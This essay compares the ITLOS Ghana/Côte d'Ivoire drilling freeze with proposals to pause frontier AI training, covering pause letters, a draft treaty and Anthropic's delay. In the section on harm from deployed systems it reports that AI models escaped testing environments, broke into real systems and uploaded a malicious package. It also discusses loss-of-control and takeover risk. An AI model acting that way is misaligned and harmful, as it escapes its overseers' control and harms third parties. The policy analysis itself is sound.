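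One possible answer is that a state might still claim compensation for unjust enrichment, as Jin-Hyun Paik, one of the five judges, suggested in *Separate Opinion of Judge Paik* (2017). Under this principle, someone who gains at another's expense, without a legal basis for keeping the gain, should give it back even if they did nothing wrong. That would fit a case where a state sold its neighbour's oil by honest mistake. But Paik mentioned it only as an example, and if both states had a genuine entitlement to the seabed before the judgment, Ghana could argue that its own entitlement was the legal basis for keeping the money.

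The ban on new drilling is easier to reconcile with the Judgment. Probably the best defence of the Order is that Article 290 allows a court to "preserve" rights, and an act can threaten a right without being unlawful. If Côte d'Ivoire had won the area, it would have received a seabed with Ghana's wells in it, whether or not the drilling had violated its rights.

But the same defence would have supported a much wider freeze. If nobody has to repay the proceeds of oil sold before the judgment, the eventual owner loses them as permanently as the crushed rock, which removes the reason for treating lost revenue as repairable. A state asking for provisional measures today could use the 2017 ruling to argue that production should stop as well, or at least that the income should go into a separate account. Its opponent could reply, citing the same ruling, that a right nobody can violate before judgment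 needs no protection. Both arguments remain open because the judges did not mention paragraph 88 when they decided that Ghana had violated no right.

### The duty not to hamper an agreement

Article 83(3) of UNCLOS gives both states a duty not to "jeopardize or hamper" a final agreement, regardless of who owns the seabed. It also requires them to make every effort to reach "provisional arrangements of a practical nature", such as sharing the income from a field. The judges read both as duties to try, and held that they apply from the start of a boundary dispute until an agreement or a judgment ends it.

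The Special Chamber quickly rejected the claim that Ghana had failed to negotiate a provisional arrangement, because Côte d'Ivoire had never proposed one and had only asked Ghana to stop work. It gave two reasons for finding that Ghana had not breached the duty not to hamper an agreement, but commentators have found neither convincing.

In paragraph 632, the judges gave Ghana credit under Article 83(3) for having "finally suspended its activities" by carrying out the Order. Bankes objects that the duty under that article began years before the Order, so obeying the Order could at most have ended a breach. Ermolina and Yiallourides add that Ghana stopped starting new wells because a court told it to, which is weak evidence of restraint between 2009 and 2015. The credit is also hard to reconcile with the judges' ruling, a few pages later, that Ghana had not breached the Order because it was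 entitled to continue drilling on existing wells.

The judges added that it would have been "preferable" for Ghana to suspend its oil activities when Côte d'Ivoire asked. This is surprising, because they had themselves refused to order a full suspension. Van Logchem reads the remark as a wish about what the law should be, not a finding about what it was. The timing explains some of the contradiction. When Côte d'Ivoire sent its formal notices in September 2011, most of the money for TEN was still unspent, so stopping would have cost far less. But the judges did not explain, as they needed to, why carrying on was lawful if Ghana should have stopped in 2011 and the treaty required "every effort" not to hamper an agreement.

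The judges' other reason, in paragraph 633, was the wording of Côte d'Ivoire's request. Côte d'Ivoire had asked them to declare that Ghana's activities "in the Ivorian maritime area" violated Article 83(3). Ghana had worked only in waters the judges had just awarded to Ghana, so no activity matched the description. Bankes calls this a drafting slip without which Côte d'Ivoire "surely had a good case". He accepts that the judges might have exceeded their powers by granting something Côte d'Ivoire had not requested.

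That may be too generous to the judges, because Côte d'Ivoire had told them what it meant. By their own summary, it argued that drilling could violate Article 83(3) even in an area they did not "declare to be Ivorian", and cited the 2007 award against Guyana, which had drilled in waters that proved to be its own. *The Curious Case of Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* also points out that the judges read "Ivorian maritime area" inconsistently within the same request. On sovereign rights, they were willing to assume that some of the work had taken place in Ivorian waters and still cleared Ghana, but on Article 83(3) they treated the fact that the work was outside Ivorian waters as decisive.

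More fundamentally, Van Logchem objects that the judges used hindsight. The duty exists to restrain states while nobody knows where the boundary will be. If a state can escape the duty by being awarded the area later, the duty gives no guidance when the state is deciding whether to drill.

### Paik's separate opinion

Paik voted with his colleagues on Article 83(3), but only for what he called a "formalistic reason", the wording of the request. He believed that Ghana had breached the duty and said he would have voted differently if the request had not mentioned an Ivorian area.

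He judged activities in disputed waters by their effect on the negotiations, which depends on the type of activity, where and when it happens, and how the state carries it out. He did not think the duty banned all activity there, or that a judge could list in advance what was allowed. Permanent damage to the seabed was one factor among several, so even a survey could be a breach if it caused enough tension. He also warned against borrowing the Order's test of irreparable prejudice, because Article 83(3) is meant to help two governments reach an agreement.

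Paik counted at least 30 drilling operations in the disputed area between 2010 and 2014, while the two governments were negotiating. Some were very close to the line Ghana claimed. Ghana had apparently given no notice of them, and it had stepped up the work despite Côte d'Ivoire's requests in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that it stop. Paik accepted that Ghana had long had reason to think Côte d'Ivoire consented, but he thought Ghana no longer had reason to think so after February 2009, when Côte d'Ivoire proposed a different boundary.

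The weak point in his case is the evidence that drilling affected the talks. He conceded that Côte d'Ivoire had not fully shown this and that the minutes of the ten meetings gave no clear indication either way. He inferred it from the amount of money invested, which he thought must have left Ghana little room to compromise. The inference is reasonable, but the talks might have failed anyway. Tsikata, who had read the minutes, thought the two sides were so far apart that he could hardly see how they could have settled. Ghana insisted on equidistance throughout, and Côte d'Ivoire rejected it. Tsikata was on Ghana's side, and a country that has invested billions of dollars has an obvious reason to insist on the line that protects its investment. Still, Ghana had favoured that line long before it found any oil there.

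Paik also worried about the combined effect of the two rulings. The judges had decided that good-faith drilling violates no sovereign right, which left Article 83(3) as the only reliable legal restraint on states in disputed waters. He wrote that by condoning activity on Ghana's scale, the judges had sent "a wrong signal" to states considering what to do in other disputed waters.

### What can be said for the Judgment

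The ruling on sovereign rights solves a problem for governments, because courts often take years to settle a boundary and nobody can be sure beforehand where it will run. If the winner could claim damages for everything its neighbour had done on the wrong side, a cautious government would have to stop work wherever the other side made a claim. Côte d'Ivoire had moved its claim several times, most recently in May 2014, so the area in which Ghana risked liability would have moved with it. The rule protects both countries equally, since Côte d'Ivoire would also have been safe if it had drilled in waters that later went to Ghana.

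Tsikata suggests that the judges were "torn". They had essentially confirmed the boundary Ghana claimed, and both countries had worked on either side of it for decades, but the judges were uneasy that Ghana had not held back once Côte d'Ivoire proposed a different line. This may explain why they expressed a preference instead of finding a breach. Van Logchem criticizes the ruling but accepts that it may depend too heavily on unusual facts, above all a field close to production, to offer much guidance for other disputes.

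These points justify the ruling on sovereign rights better than the one on Article 83(3). It would be harsh to make a state pay compensation for guessing wrongly about a boundary, but Article 83(3) requires only restraint once the state knows that a dispute exists. The penalty would also have been light, because for this breach Côte d'Ivoire asked only for a declaration that Ghana had acted unlawfully. The judges could have spared Ghana from paying compensation retrospectively and still found that it had drilled too much during the negotiations.

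### Somalia v. Kenya

In October 2021, the International Court of Justice applied the new rule to Somalia's complaint that Kenya had licensed blocks, run surveys and drilled in waters that both countries claimed (ICJ, 2021). The Court quoted paragraph 592 of the Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire Judgment and found no evidence that Kenya had made its claim in bad faith. It therefore held that Kenya had not violated Somalia's rights, even by working in areas that the judgment assigned to Somalia.

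This gave the rule more weight than it had in 2017. The Special Chamber had been discussing a hypothetical case, but here the rule affected the result, because most of the disputed area between Kenya and Somalia went to Somalia. The Court did not repeat the theory that a judgment creates the boundary. *A Commentary on the Dispute Concerning the Maritime Delimitation* (British Institute of International and Comparative Law, 2021) nevertheless reads the decision as an endorsement of that theory, and calls this regrettable. It also calls the good-faith test vague. Kenya had marked out oil blocks across the whole disputed area, some far beyond the equidistance line, and the commentary raises the question of what would count as bad faith if this did not.

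The case did not settle the question of compensation. Somalia told the Court that it was not insisting on payment for past violations, and asked instead for the technical data Kenya had gathered in what proved to be Somali waters. The Court found no violation, so Somalia did not get the data. In 2015 the Special Chamber had thought the loss of control over such information serious enough to justify a separate measure in its order.

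On Article 83(3), the Court was stricter than the Special Chamber. Somalia had complained about conduct "in the disputed area", which avoided Côte d'Ivoire's drafting problem, and the Court did not excuse Kenya on the ground that some of the area turned out to be Kenyan. It adopted the Special Chamber's definition of when the duty applies and dated the dispute from 2009. Kenya had argued that the duty does not cover activities begun before a dispute, but the Court looked at whatever Kenya had done after 2009, which seems to leave no exemption for projects already under way.

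The Court then returned to the physical test from the earlier cases. Licences and seismic surveys were temporary and had not been shown to hamper an agreement, but drilling might hamper one because it could change the seabed permanently. Somalia pointed to four wells drilled by 2011 and to later drilling operations, but according to BIICL the Court found too little evidence that Kenya had carried out drilling of that kind after the dispute arose. The judges rejected Somalia's claim unanimously (ICJ press release, 2021), though a similar claim might succeed against a state that drills as openly as Ghana did.

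### Whether to drill before a court rules

Several critics think the 2017 ruling encourages states to drill first. Van Logchem calls it a "carte blanche" for any state with an honest claim. Ermolina and Yiallourides expect governments to hurry oilfields into production so that a later judgment changes little in practice. Ma, in *Ghana v. Côte d'Ivoire* (2017), defends the refusal to stop work at TEN because the work there was much larger than the exploratory drilling in Guyana's case. But Ma warns that states now have a reason to drill as much as they can before a ruling.

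A government making that decision faces roughly these outcomes:

| | The court awards it the area | The court awards the area to its neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| It drills before the ruling | keeps the field and earns income years sooner | loses the field and the money spent on it, but may keep the income already earned |
| It waits | keeps the field, with the income delayed | loses nothing it has built |

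As Ma notes, drilling does not improve a state's chances of winning the disputed area, because the judges gave no weight to oil activity when they drew the boundary. Drilling may breach Article 83(3), but the only penalty could be a declaration of the breach.

The bigger deterrent is the risk of losing the investment. Tullow expected to spend about $5 billion on TEN before first oil, and by the date of the Judgment the field had probably produced about $1 billion worth. If the judges had given TEN to Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana's licensees would have lost most of their investment, whether or not anyone had to pay damages. Tsikata recalls that some of Ghana's other licensees cited the uncertainty of the lawsuit as a reason to delay even work that the Order did not prohibit.

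A government therefore has a strong incentive to drill early only if it expects to win, as Ghana did. The incentive is even stronger for a single exploration well. At Tullow's rates, 30 to 40 days of drilling would cost about $40 million to $50 million, and the well might show whether the block was worth disputing.

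## The case for stopping new AI training runs but not existing deployments

People have proposed halting frontier AI training while existing systems stay in use since at least 2023, but nobody appears to have based such a proposal on the 2015 Order. Legal writers who want to restrain AI have looked elsewhere. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, is an argument from human rights law and the precautionary principle. The argument below is therefore a new one, made by putting AI where the judges had oil. It has four premises:

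1. A new frontier training run creates something that nobody can undo.
2. Deployed systems do limited harm, or harm that someone can repair.
3. Withdrawing deployed systems would impose a heavy burden and create dangers of its own.
4. The freeze is temporary.

If all four premises are true, developers should stop new runs and keep existing systems going. The second premise goes further than the Order did. The judges accepted that work on existing wells would also alter the seabed, and they allowed it mainly because halting it would harm Ghana. They hardly had to consider the fourth premise, because their final judgment would end the freeze.

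### Two earlier proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, and it urged developers to use the pause to make existing systems safer and more accurate. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

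No leading laboratory agreed to pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, but he was describing its schedule and had not accepted the letter's demand. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. No government imposed a moratorium, and several companies worked on larger models during the six months, which ended in September. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety that November, though it is hard to say how much the letter had to do with it.

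The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a more detailed version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI.

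The draft estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows. Under the treaty, a company could keep running DeepSeek-R1 but could not train another model on the same scale, even if the new one were no more capable. The Order had a similar effect on Tullow, which could use its existing wells but could not drill an identical one beside them.

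### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since applied part of this division to itself. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for AI legislation and several steps the company had taken voluntarily. The main step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data.

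In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei gave two main reasons for the delay. Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. It also wanted to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

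Existing Claude models stayed in service. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists five that customers could still use and finds nothing in the essay to suggest that Anthropic would withdraw or alter any of them. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment, security and safeguards.

Two other measures affected models that Anthropic had already trained. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, or filters for dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*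 (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, roughly a twentieth of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei expected a larger effect, writing in a footnote that smaller-scale research, which Anthropic has not paused, would let the company make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

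The two estimates may be compatible because one concerns when the next Claude arrives and the other concerns when somebody builds a dangerous system. The next Claude could arrive several weeks late without much change to the second date, because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods in the meantime and use them in January, and its rivals have not stopped.

Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

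Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. One day's trading is weak evidence of what a freeze would cost. Shareholders may have liked the caution, or they may have concluded, like Lifland, that the delay would change very little.

### Whether anyone can undo a training run

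A training run is in one way much easier to undo than a borehole. The ITLOS Special Chamber looked for "significant and permanent modification of the physical character" of the area. A company that regrets a training run can delete the weights, and little then remains except the cost of the electricity and what its staff have learned.

A company cannot recall a model's weights once somebody outside it has a copy. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on request, and within about a week copies were circulating on the internet. Other developers publish their weights deliberately. The irreversible step comes after training, so a ban on training is a precaution against a leak or release that might happen later. Training may still be the right place to intervene, because nobody can steal a model that does not exist, and Anthropic evidently doubted that its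 security was good enough for its next one. But thieves can also take the weights of existing models, so a new run adds to the danger only to the extent that the new model can do more.

Training methods are harder to delete than model weights. Engineers who learn how to train a better model keep that knowledge and can take it to another company, much as oil companies kept what they learned from a well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take only 10^24 about two years from now and would fall below their limit. Their treaty therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. A freeze on large runs alone would still allow that research, just as the Order stopped new wells but not surveys.

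The most serious irreversible harm would be losing control of an AI system. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligent AI could permanently disempower humanity and probably cause its extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents, drawn from top AI conferences, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey is good evidence that many experts take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence about whether the next training run is the dangerous one.

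Nobody can reliably predict what abilities a training run will produce, which is why Scher and colleagues want to set the limit low. The first premise is therefore plausible as a claim about risk, though most runs will probably be reversible. The judges in Hamburg had an easier case, because every new well would certainly have permanently altered the seabed.

### Harm from systems already in use

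Some of the harm that people attribute to deployed AI is irreversible. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. If the parents are right, a court can award them money but cannot undo their son's death, so the second premise is false as it stands.

Existing systems have also helped people attack third parties. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts but could not recover whatever they had copied.

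In the summer of 2026, models from several companies also escaped their testing environments and, as Johnson reports, sometimes broke into real systems while pursuing a goal. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to a public library of Python code. Because these incidents happened during tests, they are better evidence about the dangers of testing a trained model than about the products people use every day.

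A more defensible version of the premise is that current systems cause harm on a limited scale and developers can correct them without withdrawing them. OpenAI, for example, added parental controls to ChatGPT the month after the Raine lawsuit. Correcting systems while they stay in use resembles the Order, which let work continue under strict monitoring. This version of the premise also avoids relying too heavily on compensation, which the 2017 Judgment showed to be a weak safeguard when nobody has a clear duty to pay. A family suing an AI company can at least use ordinary liability law, but the victim of an anonymous hacker who used a downloaded model may have nobody to sue.

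Even this version has trouble with the use of deployed AI to build more AI. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Gould and Bostock say waiting periods achieve so little because, while a new model sits idle, research continues with the best deployed one, which is only slightly behind. It is as if the wells at TEN could help drill the next field.

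Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that once a trained system could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. The second condition no longer looks remote. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A freeze that leaves existing systems alone would therefore need a separate rule for their use in AI research, or the exemption could undo much of the freeze.

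### The cost of switching systems off

The nearest thing to an experiment on withdrawing a deployed AI system took place in Italy. On 31 March 2023 the country's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italin programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose in Italy.

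Some of these programmers had probably regained access to ChatGPT, so the recovery is less reassuring than it looks. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, and companies have since built AI into their ordinary work. Rojas describes Anthropic's coding and agent tools as deeply embedded in business software. A general withdrawal today would very likely cause more disruption, though the Italian figures cannot show how much.

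People also object when a company retires a single model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it to paying customers within days because many users complained. Some had become attached to its manner, and others had built their routines around it. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. These users could still use a newer model, so losing GPT-4o was a much smaller burden than losing every model would be.

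The judges in 2015 also worried that equipment would deteriorate if work stopped and endanger the sea. That concern does not apply to a model's weights, which do not deteriorate when unused. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly for as long as the company exists, and with enough chips it could put a withdrawn model back into service. The harm would fall instead on customers, who would have had to rewrite their software or hire people to do the work by hand.

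Amodei's essay describes a danger comparable to the one at sea. He argues that well-made AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If the companies withdrew their models, attackers would still have the ones they had downloaded, and defenders might not have anything as good. This concern is reasonable, but like Ghana's warning about its wells, it comes from a party that would lose a lot of money in a halt. It also justifies a narrower exception than the one it is used to defend, since a government could keep AI available for cyber defence while restricting other uses.

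So the third premise is largely right about the burden but weaker about the danger. The burden is also a reason to act early, because it grows as more businesses come to rely on AI.

### What would end the freeze

The Order lasted 29 months. Ghana did not know in advance exactly when the judgment would come, but it knew that one would. No court will rule on whether superintelligence is safe, and it is not obvious what evidence would settle the question.

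Some proposals set a date instead. The 2023 letter's signatories called for a pause of at least six months, which might have been long enough to write some rules but was hardly long enough to solve the problems they described. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scher and colleagues set no date. They suggest lifting the restrictions when researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on which methods work, and when there are strong controls against misuse. They accept that this could take decades.

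| Freeze | What stops | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Order, 2015 | new wells | work on wells already drilled | the judgment |
| Open letter, 2023 | training beyond GPT-4 | existing systems | at least six months passing |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | large training runs and research towards superintelligence | existing systems and permitted smaller runs | proof that alignment methods work, among other conditions |
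| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | pretraining of its next model | existing models and smaller-scale research | the company's own satisfaction, in January or later |

The length of a freeze matters. The ban on new wells harmed Ghana mainly by making it wait a little over two years, but waiting decades for better AI could do much more serious harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If more capable AI would speed up medicine as he expects, a long freeze would also cause irreparable harm, because some people would die waiting for a cure. Supporters of a freeze can reply that extinction would be far worse and that existing systems can already help with medical research. But they cannot treat delay as merely a financial loss, as the judges could.

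The fourth premise therefore needs a deadline at which someone must decide again, ideally someone other than the company that wants to start training. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if its progress on safety and security is not good enough by January, but Anthropic itself will judge whether that progress is good enough.

### Restricting release, stopping everything or stopping nothing

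Many lawmakers would rather control deployment. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

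There are good arguments for regulating the public release of models rather than their training. Most harm to the public comes from what people do with a model or what it does in the world, and inspectors can test a finished model but can only guess at the abilities of an untrained one. Regulating only release also leaves research unrestricted. But a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and thieves can copy it during that time. The incidents of summer 2026 happened in testing, so a rule about public release would not have prevented them. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment too. Lifland agrees, although he expects the decisions to involve contested judgement calls.

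Others think Anthropic should stop development altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the 14-day wait amounts to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver needs to stop. Lifland's group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the group would resume as slowly as it could without losing. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new federal department to police the industry.

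Häggström and Lifland are mainly concerned with development, and neither proposes in these posts to take today's chatbots away from the public. The best argument for also restricting current systems follows from the condition set by Scher and colleagues. If those systems can already do much of the work of building their successors, stopping only the training runs lets the most important part of the process continue.

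On the other side, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He still wants to go more slowly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that things will go well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. That is a fair criticism of Amodei's belief about safety, but his concern about authoritarian states does not depend on that belief. President Trump has opposed regulation more generally, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

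### Where AI differs from the oil dispute

The Order protected Côte d'Ivoire's claim to a resource, whereas people who want to freeze AI training mostly want to protect everyone else from danger. Côte d'Ivoire also argued that Ghana's drilling was polluting the sea, which is closer to the argument for an AI freeze, but the judges rejected that argument for lack of evidence. Someone who cites the Order to justify an AI freeze is therefore relying on a ruling that was granted for a different kind of reason.

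Weaker evidence could still justify stopping new AI training runs, because the possible harm is far greater than that of a few oil spills. But this is a precautionary argument, whereas the drilling ban protected a state's claimed right to control the seabed. The public has no comparable right over a company's training runs, unless courts find one in human rights law, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* proposes.

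The drilling ban also had to restrain only Ghana, and it came from a court that both states had accepted. No court has such authority over all the leading AI developers, which are in several countries. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that an international tribunal able to apply the precautionary principle to AI might be hard to find, and turns to human rights bodies partly because they already have jurisdiction over complaints.

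Competition makes this difference more important. No other country was drilling in the disputed area while Ghana waited, and the oil stayed where it was, but an AI developer that waits may be overtaken. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues think an American pause without China would gain about six months. A freeze on one company or country could therefore place a real burden on it without preventing the training run others fear. For the same reason, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.

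Finally, TEN was not yet operating when the judges let it continue. Tullow Oil (2015) did not expect it to produce oil until mid-2016. The closest AI equivalent is a model that a company has trained but not released. If the Order's exemption applied to AI in the same way, the company could finish testing that model and release it during the freeze. In November 2026, Anthropic instead held back new models it had already trained.

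The case for letting a company release such a model is weaker than Ghana's case for finishing TEN, because no customer depends on the model yet and its weights can be stored. The company would lose sales by waiting, and perhaps more if a competitor released something better in the meantime. But waiting would not leave contractors idle at a half-built oilfield, and the company could release the model later if its safeguards improved.

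## What would count as a new training run

Anyone enforcing a freeze on new AI training would soon face a case like NT07, the well that Tullow's crew started before the Order and finished in August 2015. "Training" is ambiguous in the same way as "drilling". It can mean the computation that adjusts a model's weights, or the whole project of producing a particular model. Under the first meaning, all training after the freeze date is new, while under the second, a developer could keep training the same model for years without starting a new project.

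Regulators have three main ways to decide which training runs a freeze stops. A starting-date rule stops only runs that begin after the freeze, which is roughly how the Special Chamber treated wells. A computing-power rule stops runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A capability rule stops training that would raise a model's abilities above a set level. These rules lead to different results in five awkward cases.

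| Case | Starting date | Computing power | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run half finished on the freeze date | allowed | barred if the total is over the limit | unclear until someone can test the model |
| Post-training of an existing model | allowed, if the model counts as old | depends on the amount added | barred if the model improves too much |
| A small model trained on a large one's outputs | barred | usually allowed | barred if the small model is good enough |
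| More computation per answer | allowed | allowed, unless the limit covers use | depends on how testers run the model |
| Deployed models doing AI research | allowed | allowed | barred if the models are too good at research |

### How existing rules draw the line

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they train them and, for the most powerful models, to assess the risks. Under Article 111, a company that had put a model on the European market before then has until 2 August 2027 to bring that model into compliance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk systems, but the proposal did not change the 2027 deadline.

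Article 111 goes by the date a company released its model, not the date it started training. A company that was halfway through a run on 2 August 2025 got no extra time. If the tribunal in Hamburg had applied a similar rule, it would have stopped all work on TEN, because the project was not yet producing oil.

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on the further training of a model. They date a model's lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted by PPC Land, a trade news site. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, states that any later development by the original developer belongs to the same lifecycle and is "never a new model". This rule is very close to the ruling on NT07.

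The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a substitute threshold, which the law firm Freshfields gives as a third of 10^25 operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models.

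The difference makes sense for the Commission's purpose, which is to decide who is responsible for a model. The original developer is already responsible, so calling its improved model new would add little. In a freeze, whether its improved model counts as new would matter a great deal, because the original developer is usually the company best able to turn an existing model into a much more powerful one.

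The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has no such exemption. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Besides banning runs above 10^24 operations, the draft limits post-training to 10^23, mainly to cover existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 in mid-2025. Many had openly published weights, so governments could not stop people from using them but might be able to stop people from changing them much.

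The Commission, like Scher and colleagues, cares more about capability than computation. It wants to know whether a modification significantly changes what a model can do or the risk it poses, and it uses the one-third figure as a proxy for that. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly, if anyone could predict it before training.

### A run half finished on the freeze date

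Suppose a developer plans a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations (an invented figure) and has completed half of it when the freeze begins. If the freeze covers only runs that start after that date, the developer could complete the other half and produce a new frontier model, which the freeze was meant to prevent.

Such a rule would also reward developers for starting runs just so that they count as ongoing. Kamara, Côte d'Ivoire's lawyer, warned about wells only one metre deep. That was somewhat far-fetched for oil, because rigs are so expensive to hire, but an AI developer can begin a training run in minutes, save the barely trained weights and come back to them later. It could have dozens of runs under way by the freeze date at almost no cost. Regulators could require a minimum amount of training before that date, but developers would then hurry to reach the minimum.

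Under the draft treaty, the 4 × 10^25 run would have to stop because it is far above the training limit of 10^24 operations. Smaller runs are less clear, because any training of an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force" counts as post-training, and the draft does not say whether a half-trained model has already been created. Suppose a run has used 5 × 10^23 of a planned 9 × 10^23 operations. If the whole run counts as training, it stays below 10^24 and inspectors could approve the rest, but if the remaining 4 × 10^23 operations count as post-training, they are four times the post-training limit of 10^23.

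Stopping a training run is less of a burden than stopping work on a well was. Developers routinely save copies of the weights during training and can resume from the latest one. They can also use the chips for other work, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in that work and that the total allocation fell by only around 2 percent.

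This is one week at one company, and OpenAI says only that the pattern is "consistent with substitution". Still, it weakens the arguments both for and against a freeze. A developer that has to stop one run can use the chips to train something else, so it loses less than it might claim, and the public may also gain less.

### Post-training of an existing model

Post-training an existing model is like deepening a well. In a second campaign at NT07, the crew deepened a 2,740-metre hole by 1,396 metres, or 51 percent. The Special Chamber's only test was whether the well already existed. A test that limited added depth could have covered the second campaign. The table shows the results of both tests for the well and for a hypothetical model whose training grows by the same percentage.

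| | NT07 | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| On the freeze date | 2,740 metres | 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Added afterwards | 1,396 metres | 1.53 × 10^25 operations |
| Increase | 51% | 51% |
| Did it already exist? | yes, so allowed | yes, so allowed |
| Limit of one third | 913 metres, exceeded | 10^25 operations, exceeded |

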